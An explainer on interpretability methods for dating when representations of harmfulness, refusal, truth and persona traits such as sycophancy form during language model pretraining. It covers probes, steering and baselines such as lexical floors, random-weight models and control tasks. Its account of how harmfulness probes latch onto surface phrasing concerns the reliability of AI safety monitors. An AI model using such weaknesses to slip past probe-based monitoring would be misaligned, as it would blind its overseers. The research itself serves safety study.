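# Baselines for measuring when safety-relevant representations form during language model training

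## Probes, directions and saved training checkpoints

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that start out random and change step by step during training. To find out what information a network carries, interpretability researchers run texts through it, record its internal state, and fit a small classifier that predicts some property of each text from that state. If the classifier does well on new texts, they conclude that the network represents the property. The developers of a few open models publish copies of the weights from many points in training, so researchers can repeat the measurement on each copy and report when the representation first appears. Much of this timing research concerns AI safety, with properties such as whether a request is harmful or whether a statement is true.

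### Activations and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or fragments of words), looks up each token's vector in a table, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at each layer and token position is an activation. Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo 3 7B* lists 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers for Olmo 3 7B, an open model with 7 billion weights from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). A twenty-token prompt therefore produces 640 activations, each a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

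A layer works by addition. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of interpretability research, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Attn is the attention block, which moves information between token positions. MLP is a small network that transforms each position separately, and $h'_\ell$ is the vector after attention has added its output. The formula omits a rescaling step called normalisation. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. After layer $\ell$, it equals $h_0$, the vector from the lookup table, plus everything that layers 1 to $\ell$ have added. The token's identity therefore remains one term of the sum at every layer, whether the network is trained or random.

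A language model produces a vector of activations for each token at each layer, but a classifier usually takes one vector per text. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) averages the activations over all the tokens of a sentence, while the safety probe in *Before the Last Token* (2026) uses only the final token of the prompt. Some studies report results for every layer, while others pick the layer that works best on the finished model and use it for all the earlier checkpoints.

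### Fitting and scoring a probe

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, defines probes formally. A model $f$ turns an input $x$ into a representation $f_\ell(x)$ at layer $\ell$, and a classifier $g$, the probe, maps that representation to a property $z$. Training updates $g$ while $f$ stays frozen. Belinkov points out that the resulting score depends on the probe and its dataset as well as on the model and its training data. Readers can easily forget this and treat the score as a fact about the model alone.

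Most probes in this field are linear. A linear probe computes $w \cdot h + b$, a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation $h$ plus a constant $b$, and assigns the text to one class if the result is positive and to the other if it is negative. An optimiser adjusts $w$ and $b$ to reduce errors on labelled examples. Reblitz-Richardson, for instance, fits one probe per layer to tell morally loaded sentences from neutral ones, using pairs such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman".

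There is an even simpler way to get $w$. Average the activations of the positive examples, average those of the negative examples, and subtract:

$$v = \bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-}$$

The difference-of-means direction $v$ is the mean activation on one class of prompts minus the mean activation on the other. Computing it requires no optimiser, and the projection $v \cdot h$ of an activation $h$ serves as the score. In *harmfulness directions in olmo 1*, Maruyama and Pace compute such directions for seven kinds of harmful prompt, including hate speech, financial crime and privacy violation, using harmless prompts as the other class.

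A probe has to be fitted on one set of examples, the training split, and scored on another, the held-out split. A linear probe with 4,096 adjustable weights can perfectly separate a few hundred training examples under almost any labelling, so its score on those examples is uninformative. Maruyama and Pace use 1,000 prompts per category for fitting and about 150 for testing.

A toy case shows the arithmetic. Suppose activations have only two numbers. Two harmful training prompts give (2, 3) and (4, 1), and two harmless ones give (1, 0) and (1, 2). The class means are (3, 2) and (1, 1), so the direction is (2, 1), and the score of a new activation is twice its first number plus its second. Six held-out prompts come out like this:

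| Held-out prompt | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful A | (3, 1) | 7 |
| Harmful B | (2, 2) | 6 |
| Harmful C | (1, 2) | 4 |
| Harmless D | (2, 1) | 5 |
| Harmless E | (1, 1) | 3 |
| Harmless F | (0, 1) | 1 |

Accuracy requires a threshold. The point halfway between the two class means scores 5.5, and with that as the cut-off the probe classifies every prompt correctly except C, so its accuracy is 5/6, or 0.83. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which needs no threshold, is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so chance is 0.5. Three harmful and three harmless prompts make nine pairs, and the harmful prompt scores higher in all of them except C against D, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89.

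Shifting the scores can change accuracy without changing AUROC. If we add 3 to every held-out score and keep the threshold at 5.5, C becomes correct, D and E become wrong, and accuracy falls to 0.67. The AUROC stays the same because the ranking has not changed. This makes AUROC convenient for comparing training checkpoints, since the typical size of the activations changes a good deal during training.

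A high score on held-out texts shows that a linear readout can recover the property from the activations, but not that the model uses the property when it produces text. Belinkov counts this among the main limitations of probing.

### Sparse autoencoders and steering

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can be trained without labels. It is a second network that approximates each activation $h$ as a weighted sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, $h \approx Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are directions and $z$ holds their strengths, nearly all of them zero. In the standard version that Barez and colleagues describe, training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of $z$. In the middle layers, the dictionary commonly has four to eight times as many entries as the activation has dimensions, which would mean roughly 16,000 to 33,000 entries for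 Olmo 3 7B. Researchers call the entries features, and they work out what each one stands for afterwards by looking at the texts on which it is most active. Barez and colleagues note that in a badly tuned SAE, 10 to 50% of the features can be ones that hardly ever activate. An SAE is also trained on activations from one location in one network, so a researcher who wants to follow features through training must either fit a new dictionary to each saved checkpoint or reuse an old one on activations it was not trained on.

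Steering addresses the question that probes leave open, whether a direction has any effect on behaviour. The experimenter adds the direction to the residual stream while the model is generating text and checks whether the output changes. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, use the rule

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + c\,\mu_\ell\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

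where $\mu_\ell$ is the average length of the model's activations at that layer and $c$ sets the strength as a fraction of that length. Their directions stand for personas, by which they mean behavioural dispositions such as *Evil* or *Sycophantic*. To get one, they prompt the model to write in character and then against character, have a second language model discard the continuations that are incoherent or miss the trait, and take the difference of the mean activations over what is left. The second model then rates the trait from 0 to 100 with and without steering, and the difference between the ratings is the effect. The factor $\mu_\ell$ is there because activation lengths vary so much over pretraining that a fixed push would be violent at one point and negligible at another.

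Successful steering is stronger evidence than a probe score. But Barez and colleagues caution that a direction which turns refusals on and off may be only one of the ways a model encodes refusal, or only part of the encoding.

### Stages of training and the released checkpoints

Training begins with initialisation, when software fills the weights with random numbers. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights, and the one saved before the first update is step 0. Pretraining follows initialisation and takes up nearly all of the run. The network predicts the next token over a huge body of text, and each step adjusts the weights on one batch. Ai2 divides pretraining for Olmo 3 7B into an initial stage of 5.93 trillion tokens, a midtraining stage of 100 billion tokens with more mathematics, code and question-answering, and a 50-billion-token stage that trains the model to handle long documents.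 The result is a base model, which post-training turns into an assistant. For Olmo 3, post-training consists of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example conversations, then direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program can check.

Dating a representation requires checkpoints from inside these stages, and until 2023 there were few. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released the *Pythia* suite for such studies. It has eight model sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Each size comes in two versions, one trained on a public text collection called the Pile and the other on the Pile with near-duplicates removed. Every model has 154 checkpoints, saved at step 0, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps until step 143,000. Each step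 processes about 2.1 million tokens, so the checkpoints up to step 512 cover only about the first billion tokens of a 300-billion-token run, when many of the changes of interest take place. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) also describes nine further training runs from different random seeds, which let researchers check whether a date depends on the training recipe or on the particular seed.

Ai2's OLMo models are larger and more recent. In its *OLMo* repository, Ai2 advertises OLMo 2 checkpoints "at minimum every 1000 training steps", which could mean that they are at most or at least 1,000 steps apart. The second reading seems closer to the truth for the 1-billion-parameter model, at least early in training, because Ai2 later produced a denser set. That set, *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, comes from a rerun that starts from the official step 0 and has a checkpoint every 1,000 steps for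 roughly the first 37,000 steps. Training on large clusters is not deterministic, so the rerun's weights drift away from those of the official model. The official and rerun repositories share only steps 0, 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 for comparison.

| Release | Step 0 | Checkpoints early in training |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70M to 12B | Yes | Steps 1, 2, 4 … 512, then every 1,000 (2.1 billion tokens) |
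| OLMo 2 1B, early-training rerun | Yes | Every 1,000 steps (2.1 billion tokens) |
| Olmo 3 7B | Yes | Every 1,000 steps (about 4.2 billion tokens) up to step 10,000, in the selection that Maruyama and Pace use |

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) uses another family, a set of GPT-2 models with checkpoints at steps 0, 10, 20, 40 and 80, where each step covers half a million tokens. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) adds Amber and Crystal, two 7-billion-parameter models from the LLM360 project. Some open releases are much coarser. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) announces weights from every major stage of training, but with one checkpoint per stage, a researcher can tell only that a representation was present by the end of pretraining, not when it formed. Post-training can also be studied at fine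 intervals, because Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B Instruct* comes with weights from every 20 steps of its reinforcement learning.

### What a date claims

The representations that researchers try to date in this way fall under a handful of headings:

- harmfulness, meaning whether a prompt asks for or describes something harmful;
- truth, meaning whether a statement is true;
- moral content, such as the difference between betraying someone and greeting them;
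- refusal, meaning whether the model is going to decline a request;
- persona traits, such as malice or sycophancy.

*Before the Last Token* reviews several studies arguing that models encode harmfulness and refusal along separate directions. A model can represent a request as harmful and still comply.

Papers typically claim that a model represents X from step *t*, where *t* is the onset, the first checkpoint at which a score meets some criterion. Reblitz-Richardson puts the onset of morally loaded vocabulary in OLMo 2 1B at step 1,000, and that of moral distinctions that depend on combining several words at step 5,000. Moskvoretskii and colleagues report that persona vectors form within the first 0.22% of Olmo 3's pretraining, or about 13 billion tokens. If that run were sampled every 20 billion tokens, the vectors would already work at the first checkpoint after step 0. The spacing of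 checkpoints therefore limits how precisely an onset can be dated, regardless of the probe.

These dates have practical uses. If a representation is already present in the base model, safety training did not create it, and an audit of the base model may carry over to the assistants that developers build from it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues give this as a reason for tracing persona vectors. Dates can also help developers decide when to intervene. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that tendencies acquired early in pretraining may be hard to overwrite later, and Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained models with safety data introduced at different points in the run. A developer who believed that a model began to represent harmfulness at step 5,000 might reasonably schedule safety data around that step, so the date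 needs to be accurate.

Linear probes for harmfulness score highly on finished models, but on Olmo 3 7B they score almost as highly before training begins. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) reports AUROC above 0.9 for linear probes of harmful intent on finished models, both on held-out data and on data like the training set, and concludes that harmful intent is largely linearly separable in activation space. An earlier version of Maruyama and Pace's study, *harmfulness directions in olmo*, applies the same kind of probe to Olmo 3 7B checkpoints and reports an AUROC of about 0.9 or higher from the earliest checkpoints onward, starting at step 0, when the weights are still random.

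## What a probe's score is compared with

An AUROC of 0.9 on a finished model sounds like evidence that training taught the model something about harm. The step-0 score on Olmo 3 7B shows why it isn't enough. The claim that a model represents harmfulness from step *t* rests on four premises:

1. At step *t*, the probe scores high on held-out prompts.
2. A relevant baseline scores lower on the same prompts.
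3. Training caused the gap.
4. The gap concerns harmfulness, and not something that merely goes along with harmfulness in the dataset.

The probe's own score bears only on the first premise, and interpreting it requires knowing what guessing would score. Two baselines test whether something simpler would have done as well. One is a classifier given only the text. The other is a task with arbitrary labels, which measures how much the probe can learn by itself. Comparison with an untrained model tests whether training caused the gap. No standard baseline settles whether the gap concerns harmfulness itself, so researchers have to test this by changing the prompts so that harmfulness varies independently of the features that usually accompany it.

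A researcher might take harmful prompts from a safety benchmark and harmless ones from a collection of everyday instructions, then fit a probe to each checkpoint of a model.

### Guessing

Chance is the expected score of a classifier that guesses at random, which is 0.5 for two classes. A majority classifier always gives the more common label. Its accuracy equals chance when the classes are the same size, but it is 0.90 with 100 harmful prompts and 900 harmless ones. Its AUROC is still 0.5, because it gives every prompt the same score.

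Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, report these baselines side by side for GPT-2, an early transformer language model. When the task is to decide whether two phrases refer to the same thing, their linear probe gets 81.2% right. That is 31.2 points above chance (50%) but only 2.9 points above always guessing the most common label (78.3%). On part-of-speech tagging (labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on), the probe gets 89.6% right. That is 87.5 points above chance (2.1%), 77.0 above guessing the most common label (12.6%) and 50.8 above the same kind of probe on a GPT-2 with random weights (38.8%).

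### The text without the model

An input-only classifier uses the text of each prompt and none of the model's activations. In a common version, the researcher counts the words in each prompt, gives rarer words more weight (TF-IDF weighting), and fits a linear classifier to the result. The classifier's score is the lexical floor. A fair comparison uses the same training prompts and the same held-out prompts for the classifier and the probe.

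Classifiers that use only word counts often separate harmful from harmless prompts very well, which sets a high baseline for probes. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) took harmful prompts from seven benchmarks and harmless ones from four instruction and question-answering sets, and fitted probes to the last-layer activations of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The probes consistently exceeded 98% accuracy. Naive Bayes, a simple method based on word and phrase counts, scored between 84% and 100% on the same kind of split, and above 95% for most pairs of datasets. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports that a classifier using TF-IDF (weighted word counts) reached an AUROC of 0.903 for toxicity and 0.981 for jailbreaking (attempts to talk a model out of its safety training). On jailbreaking, this beat the paper's own activation-based method, which transfers a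 probe from one model to another and reached 0.932 on one target model and 0.669 on another. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the text classifier had labelled examples and the transferred probe did not. But a baseline of 0.98 leaves almost no room for any probe to show that the model's activations add information beyond the words in the prompt.

The floor also depends on how much data the text classifier is trained on, and using fewer labels can make a probe look better by comparison. The toxicity classifier in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* scores about 0.90 with all of its roughly 5,000 training labels and 0.836 with 500.

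A more basic difficulty is that "the score of the text" depends on the classifier used. Activations are a function of the text, so they can't contain information about harmfulness that the text lacks, and a strong enough text classifier, such as another language model, could match any probe. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) compare this to encryption. An encrypted document carries the same information about its topic as the plain version, but the plain version is far more useful because it doesn't need decrypting. A lexical floor therefore measures what word counts make available to a simple classifier, and a probe that beats it shows that the network has made something else available.

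Researchers have to choose the floor, so *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes that they declare which simple inputs it may use, and choose those inputs based on the scientific question before looking at the probe scores. Garg then re-examined four well-known studies that had reported representations in language models of geographic locations, positions in the board game Othello, whether statements are true, and users' demographic traits. Some of these findings held up against a lexical floor, but the text itself largely explained others.

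Researchers sometimes use even cruder inputs. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) probes 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M for categories from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning, and compares the result with a classifier that uses only token features such as length, frequency and capitalisation. One of these features is the length of the token's weight vector at that checkpoint, so the baseline is not strictly input-only and its score can drift during training.

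### The same architecture without the training

A probe can outscore a word-count baseline even when the network has learned nothing, for instance because the network's layers mix in some information about word order. To find out what training contributed, the researcher runs the prompts through an untrained model with the target's architecture and random weights, then fits and scores a new probe in exactly the same way. None of this new probe's score can come from the model's training. The random weights may come from the step-0 checkpoint or a fresh draw.

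In *Analyzing analytical methods*, Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020) compared trained and random networks for models of spoken language. In one of their models, a classifier identified individual speech sounds only slightly better from the trained network's activations than from the random network's. This is less surprising given that random layers preserve a good deal of information about the input words or sounds. Chrupała and colleagues urge researchers to report results from random models routinely.

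A clear lead over the untrained model shows that training made harmful prompts easier to separate from harmless ones, but not what training changed. Reblitz-Richardson attributes the step-1,000 onset in OLMo 2 1B to loaded words becoming easy to separate from neutral ones. A harmfulness probe could improve in the same way, as the vectors for "bomb" and "poison" move closer together, long before the model can distinguish a dangerous request from a history question about bombs. Dating when a representation of harmfulness forms therefore requires comparing the probe's score with both the untrained model and the text classifier.

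### Arbitrary labels

A probe can also owe its score to its own capacity. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced control tasks to measure this. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the 45 real ones and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. "Run" might count as a preposition throughout. No linguistic knowledge helps with such labels, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They then defined selectivity:

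$$\text{selectivity} = \text{task accuracy} - \text{control-task accuracy}$$

High selectivity means that the probe does much better on the real labels than on arbitrary ones. Selectivity can differ widely between probes with nearly the same accuracy. On the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5, so its slightly higher accuracy on the real tags is little evidence about ELMo.

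Hewitt and Liang also compared ELMo with a random baseline, for which they fed ELMo's word vectors through layers with random weights:

| Representation | Task accuracy | Control-task accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random layers on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

On part-of-speech tagging, ELMo's second layer beats the random baseline by only 0.3 points in accuracy but by 10.8 points in selectivity. Hewitt and Liang infer that probes on the random layers rely largely on recognising words, whereas word identity is harder to read from the second layer, so a probe that does equally well there must be using something the layer has learned. The small gap in accuracy therefore doesn't show that the layer has learned nothing about parts of speech, because an untrained model can match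 a trained one on accuracy for different reasons.

Li and colleagues found that the control task doesn't isolate the probe's own contribution, as the inference requires it to. If only the probe can learn random tags, its score on them shouldn't depend much on the underlying network. They gave a control task to linear probes on trained GPT-2 and on GPT-2 with all its weights reset. Accuracy on the random tags was 48.75% with the trained network and 35.76% with the reset one. When the probe was a small neural network, accuracy fell from 69.58% to 45.71%, so the trained network was evidently helping both kinds of probe to memorise the tags.

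Selectivity and the random-model baseline can lead to opposite conclusions about a method. Li and colleagues tested one that prompts GPT-2 with a learned string of artificial tokens, so that GPT-2 itself outputs the label. It had the lowest selectivity of their three methods, at 19.8 points compared with 40.8 for the linear probe. But it was the best of the three when judged against the random-model baseline, because it scored only 13.1% on the random GPT-2, barely more than always guessing the most common label would score.

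The two papers disagree about the direction of the effect. The random network has the highest control-task accuracy in Hewitt and Liang's table, but the lower one in Li and colleagues' experiment. This is probably because the networks are random to different degrees. Hewitt and Liang used a re-randomised model, in which random values replace some or all of a trained network's weights, and they kept ELMo's trained word vectors, which identify words very well. Li and colleagues' network had no trained weights. In either case, selectivity describes a probe and a representation together. It is still useful, but a study that follows selectivity through training has to run the control task at every checkpoint and publish the accuracy curves for both tasks, since selectivity can fall just because the words have become easier to recognise.

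Control tasks also need adapting to fit the harmfulness example. Belinkov points out that they suit properties of words, and that it is less clear how to extend them to whole sentences. Labeling each prompt by coin toss would not work, because nothing in the training prompts predicts the labels of the held-out ones, so every probe would score about 0.5. The labels have to be arbitrary but still follow a rule that carries over to new prompts. One could toss a coin for each main verb, so that every "write" prompt is positive and every "explain" prompt is negative, for example, and measure how well the probe learns those labels.

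Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, build a control of this kind. They probe activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning to predict whether copying an activation into a run without the reasoning leads to the right answer. Early positions succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well by detecting position. Their control task therefore gives all activations at the same position the same random label. On Llama 3.1 8B, the real probe averages an AUROC of 0.836 and the control probe 0.615, a selectivity of 0.221. The control probe's score is above chance, which means that position is partly readable from the activations and would have inflated a comparison with chance.

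### Turning a comparison into a number

Write $s$ for the probe's score, $f$ for the floor and $c$ for the control-task score. The simplest summary is the difference from the floor, or gain:

$$\text{gain} = s - f$$

Error reduction divides the gain by the room that the floor leaves:

$$\text{error reduction} = \frac{s - f}{1 - f}$$

For accuracy, this is the fraction of the baseline's mistakes that the probe avoids. For AUROC, the mistakes are wrongly ranked pairs. Selectivity, $s - c$, is a difference like the gain, but it subtracts the score on a different task.

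These can differ on which of two checkpoints represents harmfulness better. In the invented numbers below, the floor comes from a probe on the checkpoint's own word vectors, averaged over the prompt before any layer has processed them.

| Checkpoint | $s$ | $f$ | $c$ | Gain | Error reduction | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2,000 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.55 | **0.20** | 0.50 | **0.25** |
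| Step 50,000 | **0.90** | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.15 | **0.60** | 0.20 |

At step 2,000, the baseline gets 40 prompts in 100 wrong and the probe gets 20 wrong, a reduction of half. At step 50,000, the baseline gets 25 wrong and the probe gets 10 wrong, which is a smaller reduction in prompts (15 rather than 20) but a larger share of the baseline's mistakes (60%). Accuracy and error reduction are therefore higher at the later checkpoint, while gain and selectivity are higher at the earlier one. Selectivity drops because the control score rose by 0.15 and the task score by only 0.10. Given Li and colleagues' result, it would be rash to conclude from that drop that the model represents harmfulness less well.

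Gain and error reduction can disagree about which checkpoint is better only if the floor changes between checkpoints. If the researcher uses a text classifier as the floor instead, its score is the same for every checkpoint. If that score is 0.70, the gains are 0.10 and 0.20 and the error reductions are 0.33 and 0.67, so the later checkpoint scores higher on both measures. With a single floor, the two formulas only rescale the raw score, so they rank checkpoints in the same order as it does. They still affect the onset if the criterion is a minimum gain or a minimum error reduction.

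Error reduction becomes erratic when the floor is close to 1. Against a floor of 0.98, a probe at 0.985 achieves an error reduction of 0.25 by getting one more prompt right in 200. It also assumes that a perfect score is possible. Garg replaces the 1 in the denominator with a ceiling, the best score that the full input allows:

$$\frac{s - f}{\text{ceiling} - f}$$

If the labels are so noisy that no classifier could exceed 0.95, the checkpoint at step 50,000 has achieved 0.20 of a possible 0.25 improvement over the text classifier, or 80% rather than 67%. This correction matters most when comparing datasets. In one of Garg's experiments, on small transformers that estimate a statistical quantity, the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 when the data changed. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, because the new data contained less information for the probe to recover, and the share of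 the available range that the probe recovered rose from 78% to 82%. Ceilings are hard to estimate, however, and an underestimate makes the probe look better than it is.

Every version of the gain has another weakness, which Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues identified. Suppose word counts catch the obviously harmful prompts, and the model's activations distinguish only the subtle ones, where every word is innocent. The word counts score 0.85 and the probe 0.65, so the gain is −0.20, although the model has learned exactly what the researcher was hoping for. Their remedy, conditional probing, gives the probe both sources at once:

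$$\text{score}(\text{baseline and activations}) - \text{score}(\text{baseline alone})$$

If the combination scores 0.95, the activations add 0.10. Hewitt and colleagues used this method, conditional probing, on RoBERTa, a 2019 transformer. They found that part-of-speech information beyond what a word's own vector supplies remains in much deeper layers than the plain difference suggests. Conditional probing seems the better default for dating when a representation forms if the baseline and the model are likely to do well on different prompts.

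### Two classes that differ on the surface

Harmful and harmless prompts usually come from different sources, so they differ in length, phrasing and punctuation as well as in harm. Tests for benchmark contamination, which check whether exam questions have leaked into a model's training data, have the same problem. They compare questions the model may have seen with questions it has not, and the two sets often come from different years. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) extends control tasks to this situation by requiring two controls. The first is a set of random labels, on which any score above chance points to an error in the procedure. The second is the strongest classifier one can build from the surface differences between the sets.

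Braun's surface classifier combines averaged word vectors, short character sequences, simple statistics such as length and the share of digits, and the probabilities that an unrelated language model assigns to the text. Excess separability at layer $\ell$ is the gain over it:

$$\Delta_\ell = \mathrm{BA}_\ell - \mathrm{BA}_{\text{surface}}$$

Balanced accuracy (BA) is the average of the accuracies on the two classes. The same two controls would work unchanged for harmful and harmless prompts.

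Braun also found that adding features to the surface classifier can make it a weaker baseline and the formula unreliable. In simulated data with no contamination, a test on the largest $\Delta_\ell$ should raise a false alarm 5% of the time. It did so 3% of the time when the classifier had 96 features and 98.8% of the time when it had 1,200, because it had too few examples to fit the additional features and its accuracy dropped from 0.652 to 0.570. A TF-IDF classifier with 10,000 features and a few hundred prompts has the same problem. Braun avoids it by testing how the probe's accuracy varies across layers, since the surface classifier's score is the same at every layer and cancels out. The score also cancels between checkpoints, so it doesn't affect the measured improvement from step 0 to step *t*. But if onset is defined by a fixed gain over the text classifier's score, a weak text classifier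 will make the onset too early.

Even a good surface classifier covers only the features that someone thought to include, so testing whether a probe relies on other surface features takes new prompts. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite harmful prompts as harmless ones with the same grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes on Llama 3.1 8B, trained to distinguish one benchmark's harmful prompts from everyday instructions, correctly classified only 20.6% of the rewritten prompts as harmless. GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless versions to remove the benchmark's characteristic phrasing, and the figure rose to 96.0%. The probes had mostly detected that phrasing rather than harmfulness. Alarming words also triggered false alarms on 40 to 80% of safe questions such as how to kill a Python process.

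Wang and colleagues conclude that probing doesn't capture the semantics of harmfulness, which goes a little further than their experiment supports. The experiment shows a problem with these probes and their training data. A linear probe uses whatever best separates its training examples, and the model may well represent harmfulness along another direction that better-matched prompts would reveal. Even so, these prompts can't be used to date when a representation of harmfulness forms, because the measured onset would be when the phrasing became readable.

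Reblitz-Richardson builds the separation into the dataset. The prompts come in pairs that share a verb and differ in one or two mild words, such as a lie told "to protect" or "to humiliate" someone. A TF-IDF classifier reaches only 0.63 on them, and the probe has to beat the floor by at least 10 percentage points. The probe is also trained on three types of sentence and tested on a fourth, which has almost none of the same distinguishing words, so it can't succeed by recognising particular words.

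## Why probes succeed on networks that have learned nothing

A network with random weights has learned nothing about harm, but it represents different words differently, and on many datasets a probe needs little more than that to succeed. Initialisation gives every token its own random vector, so "bomb" has the same vector wherever it appears, and that vector differs from the one for "bread". A probe trained on labelled prompts can then learn which of these vectors tend to appear in harmful requests.

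### A probe on random vectors counts words

Take a text and let $x_t$ be the fraction of its tokens that are token $t$. If $e_t$ is the random vector for token $t$, the average of the vectors that enter the first layer is

$$h = \sum_t x_t\, e_t = E x$$

where the columns of the matrix $E$ are the token vectors. The mean-pooled activation $h$ is therefore a random projection of the text's word frequencies $x$. A linear probe on $h$ computes

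$$w \cdot h + b = \sum_t x_t\,(w \cdot e_t) + b$$

This is a bag-of-words classifier, which adds up a weight for each word and ignores word order. The weight of token $t$ is $w \cdot e_t$. The probe has only the $d$ numbers in $w$ (4,096 for Olmo 3 7B) to adjust, and they determine every token's weight, so it can't set each weight independently.

Whether that restricts the probe in practice depends on how many distinct tokens the dataset contains. If there are at most $d$ and their vectors are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), then for any set of weights there is a $w$ that produces it, and the probe can match any bag-of-words classifier on that dataset. Random vectors are almost certain to be independent when there are at most $d$ of them. With more than $d$ tokens, some combinations of weights are impossible.

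A toy vocabulary shows both cases. Each vector has three numbers, and the probe has no constant $b$, which would give it one more number to adjust.

| Token | Random vector | Weight if $w$ = (0.6, −0.2, −0.8) | Weight if $w$ = (0.45, 0.1, −0.35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| make | (1, −1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| bomb | (2, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| bread | (0, 1, 1) | −1 | −0.25 |
| poison | (1, 1, 1) | −0.4 | 0.2 |

Suppose the training prompts contain only the words "make", "bomb" and "bread". The first $w$ gives them the weights 0, 1 and −1, which someone designing a word-count classifier by hand might choose. "Make bomb" averages to (1.5, 0, 0.5) and scores 0.5, while "make bread" averages to (0.5, 0, 1) and scores −0.5. The probe learned to associate "bomb" with danger from the labels, since nothing in the word's vector, (2, 1, 0), indicates danger.

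"Poison" never appeared in training, so its weight under the first $w$ depends on the random vector it was assigned. That weight is −0.4, so "make poison" scores −0.2 and the probe classifies it as harmless. If we add "poison" to the training prompts, the probe has four weights to set and only three numbers to set them with. It can't give both harmful words a weight of 1 and "bread" a weight of −1 without giving "make" a weight of 7. The second $w$ still puts every word on the right side of zero, but it gives "poison" only a fifth of the weight of "bomb", so the restriction shrinks the margin between the classes before it causes any errors.

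### Why the projection loses so little

Real datasets can easily contain more distinct tokens than the activation has dimensions. The projection still preserves most of what a classifier needs, because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles to each other. If the entries are independent with mean 0 and variance $1/d$, each token vector has a length close to 1, and the dot product of two different token vectors is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.016 for $d = 4{,}096$. For two texts with word frequencies $x$ and $y$, nearly all the cross terms in the squared distance are therefore tiny, and

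$$\lVert Ex - Ey \rVert^2 \approx \lVert x - y \rVert^2$$

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma makes this precise. In its version for normally distributed entries, the probability that a random projection to $k$ dimensions changes a given squared distance by more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ is at most

$$2\,e^{-k(\varepsilon^2/4 \,-\, \varepsilon^3/6)}$$

A set of 2,300 prompts has about 2.6 million pairs. With 4,096 dimensions, the probability that the projection changes the squared distance between at least one pair by more than 15% is at most about 0.5%. This bound doesn't depend on vocabulary size, so it is the same whether the prompts contain 3,000 distinct tokens or 30,000. If harmful and harmless prompts are well separated by their word frequencies, they will remain so after the projection.

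The same approximation applies to difference-of-means directions. On an untrained model, the direction is $E(\bar{x}^{+} - \bar{x}^{-})$, the projection of the difference between the two classes' average word frequencies. A prompt's score is then roughly $(\bar{x}^{+} - \bar{x}^{-}) \cdot x$, which is high if the prompt uses words that are more common in the harmful class. Computing the direction without an optimiser therefore doesn't prevent it from separating the classes on an untrained model.

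### What random layers do to the signal

Researchers usually probe a later layer, after many random transformations. The residual stream at that layer is a sum that still includes the token vectors, and the outputs the layers add to it also depend on the words.

An attention head in an untrained model scores each pair of positions with a dot product of random projections. If the initial weights are small, these scores are all close to zero, and the head gives nearly equal weight to the current token and every earlier one. Its output is then roughly the average of those tokens' vectors multiplied by a random matrix, which is another random projection of word frequencies. This is how a probe can work on the final token alone. The average of 20 nearly perpendicular vectors is only about $1/\sqrt{20}$, or 0.22, times as long as one of them, so the signal from the rest of the prompt is weaker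 than the final token's own vector. But if every prompt ends with the same token, as in most chat formats, that vector is constant and doesn't interfere with the probe.

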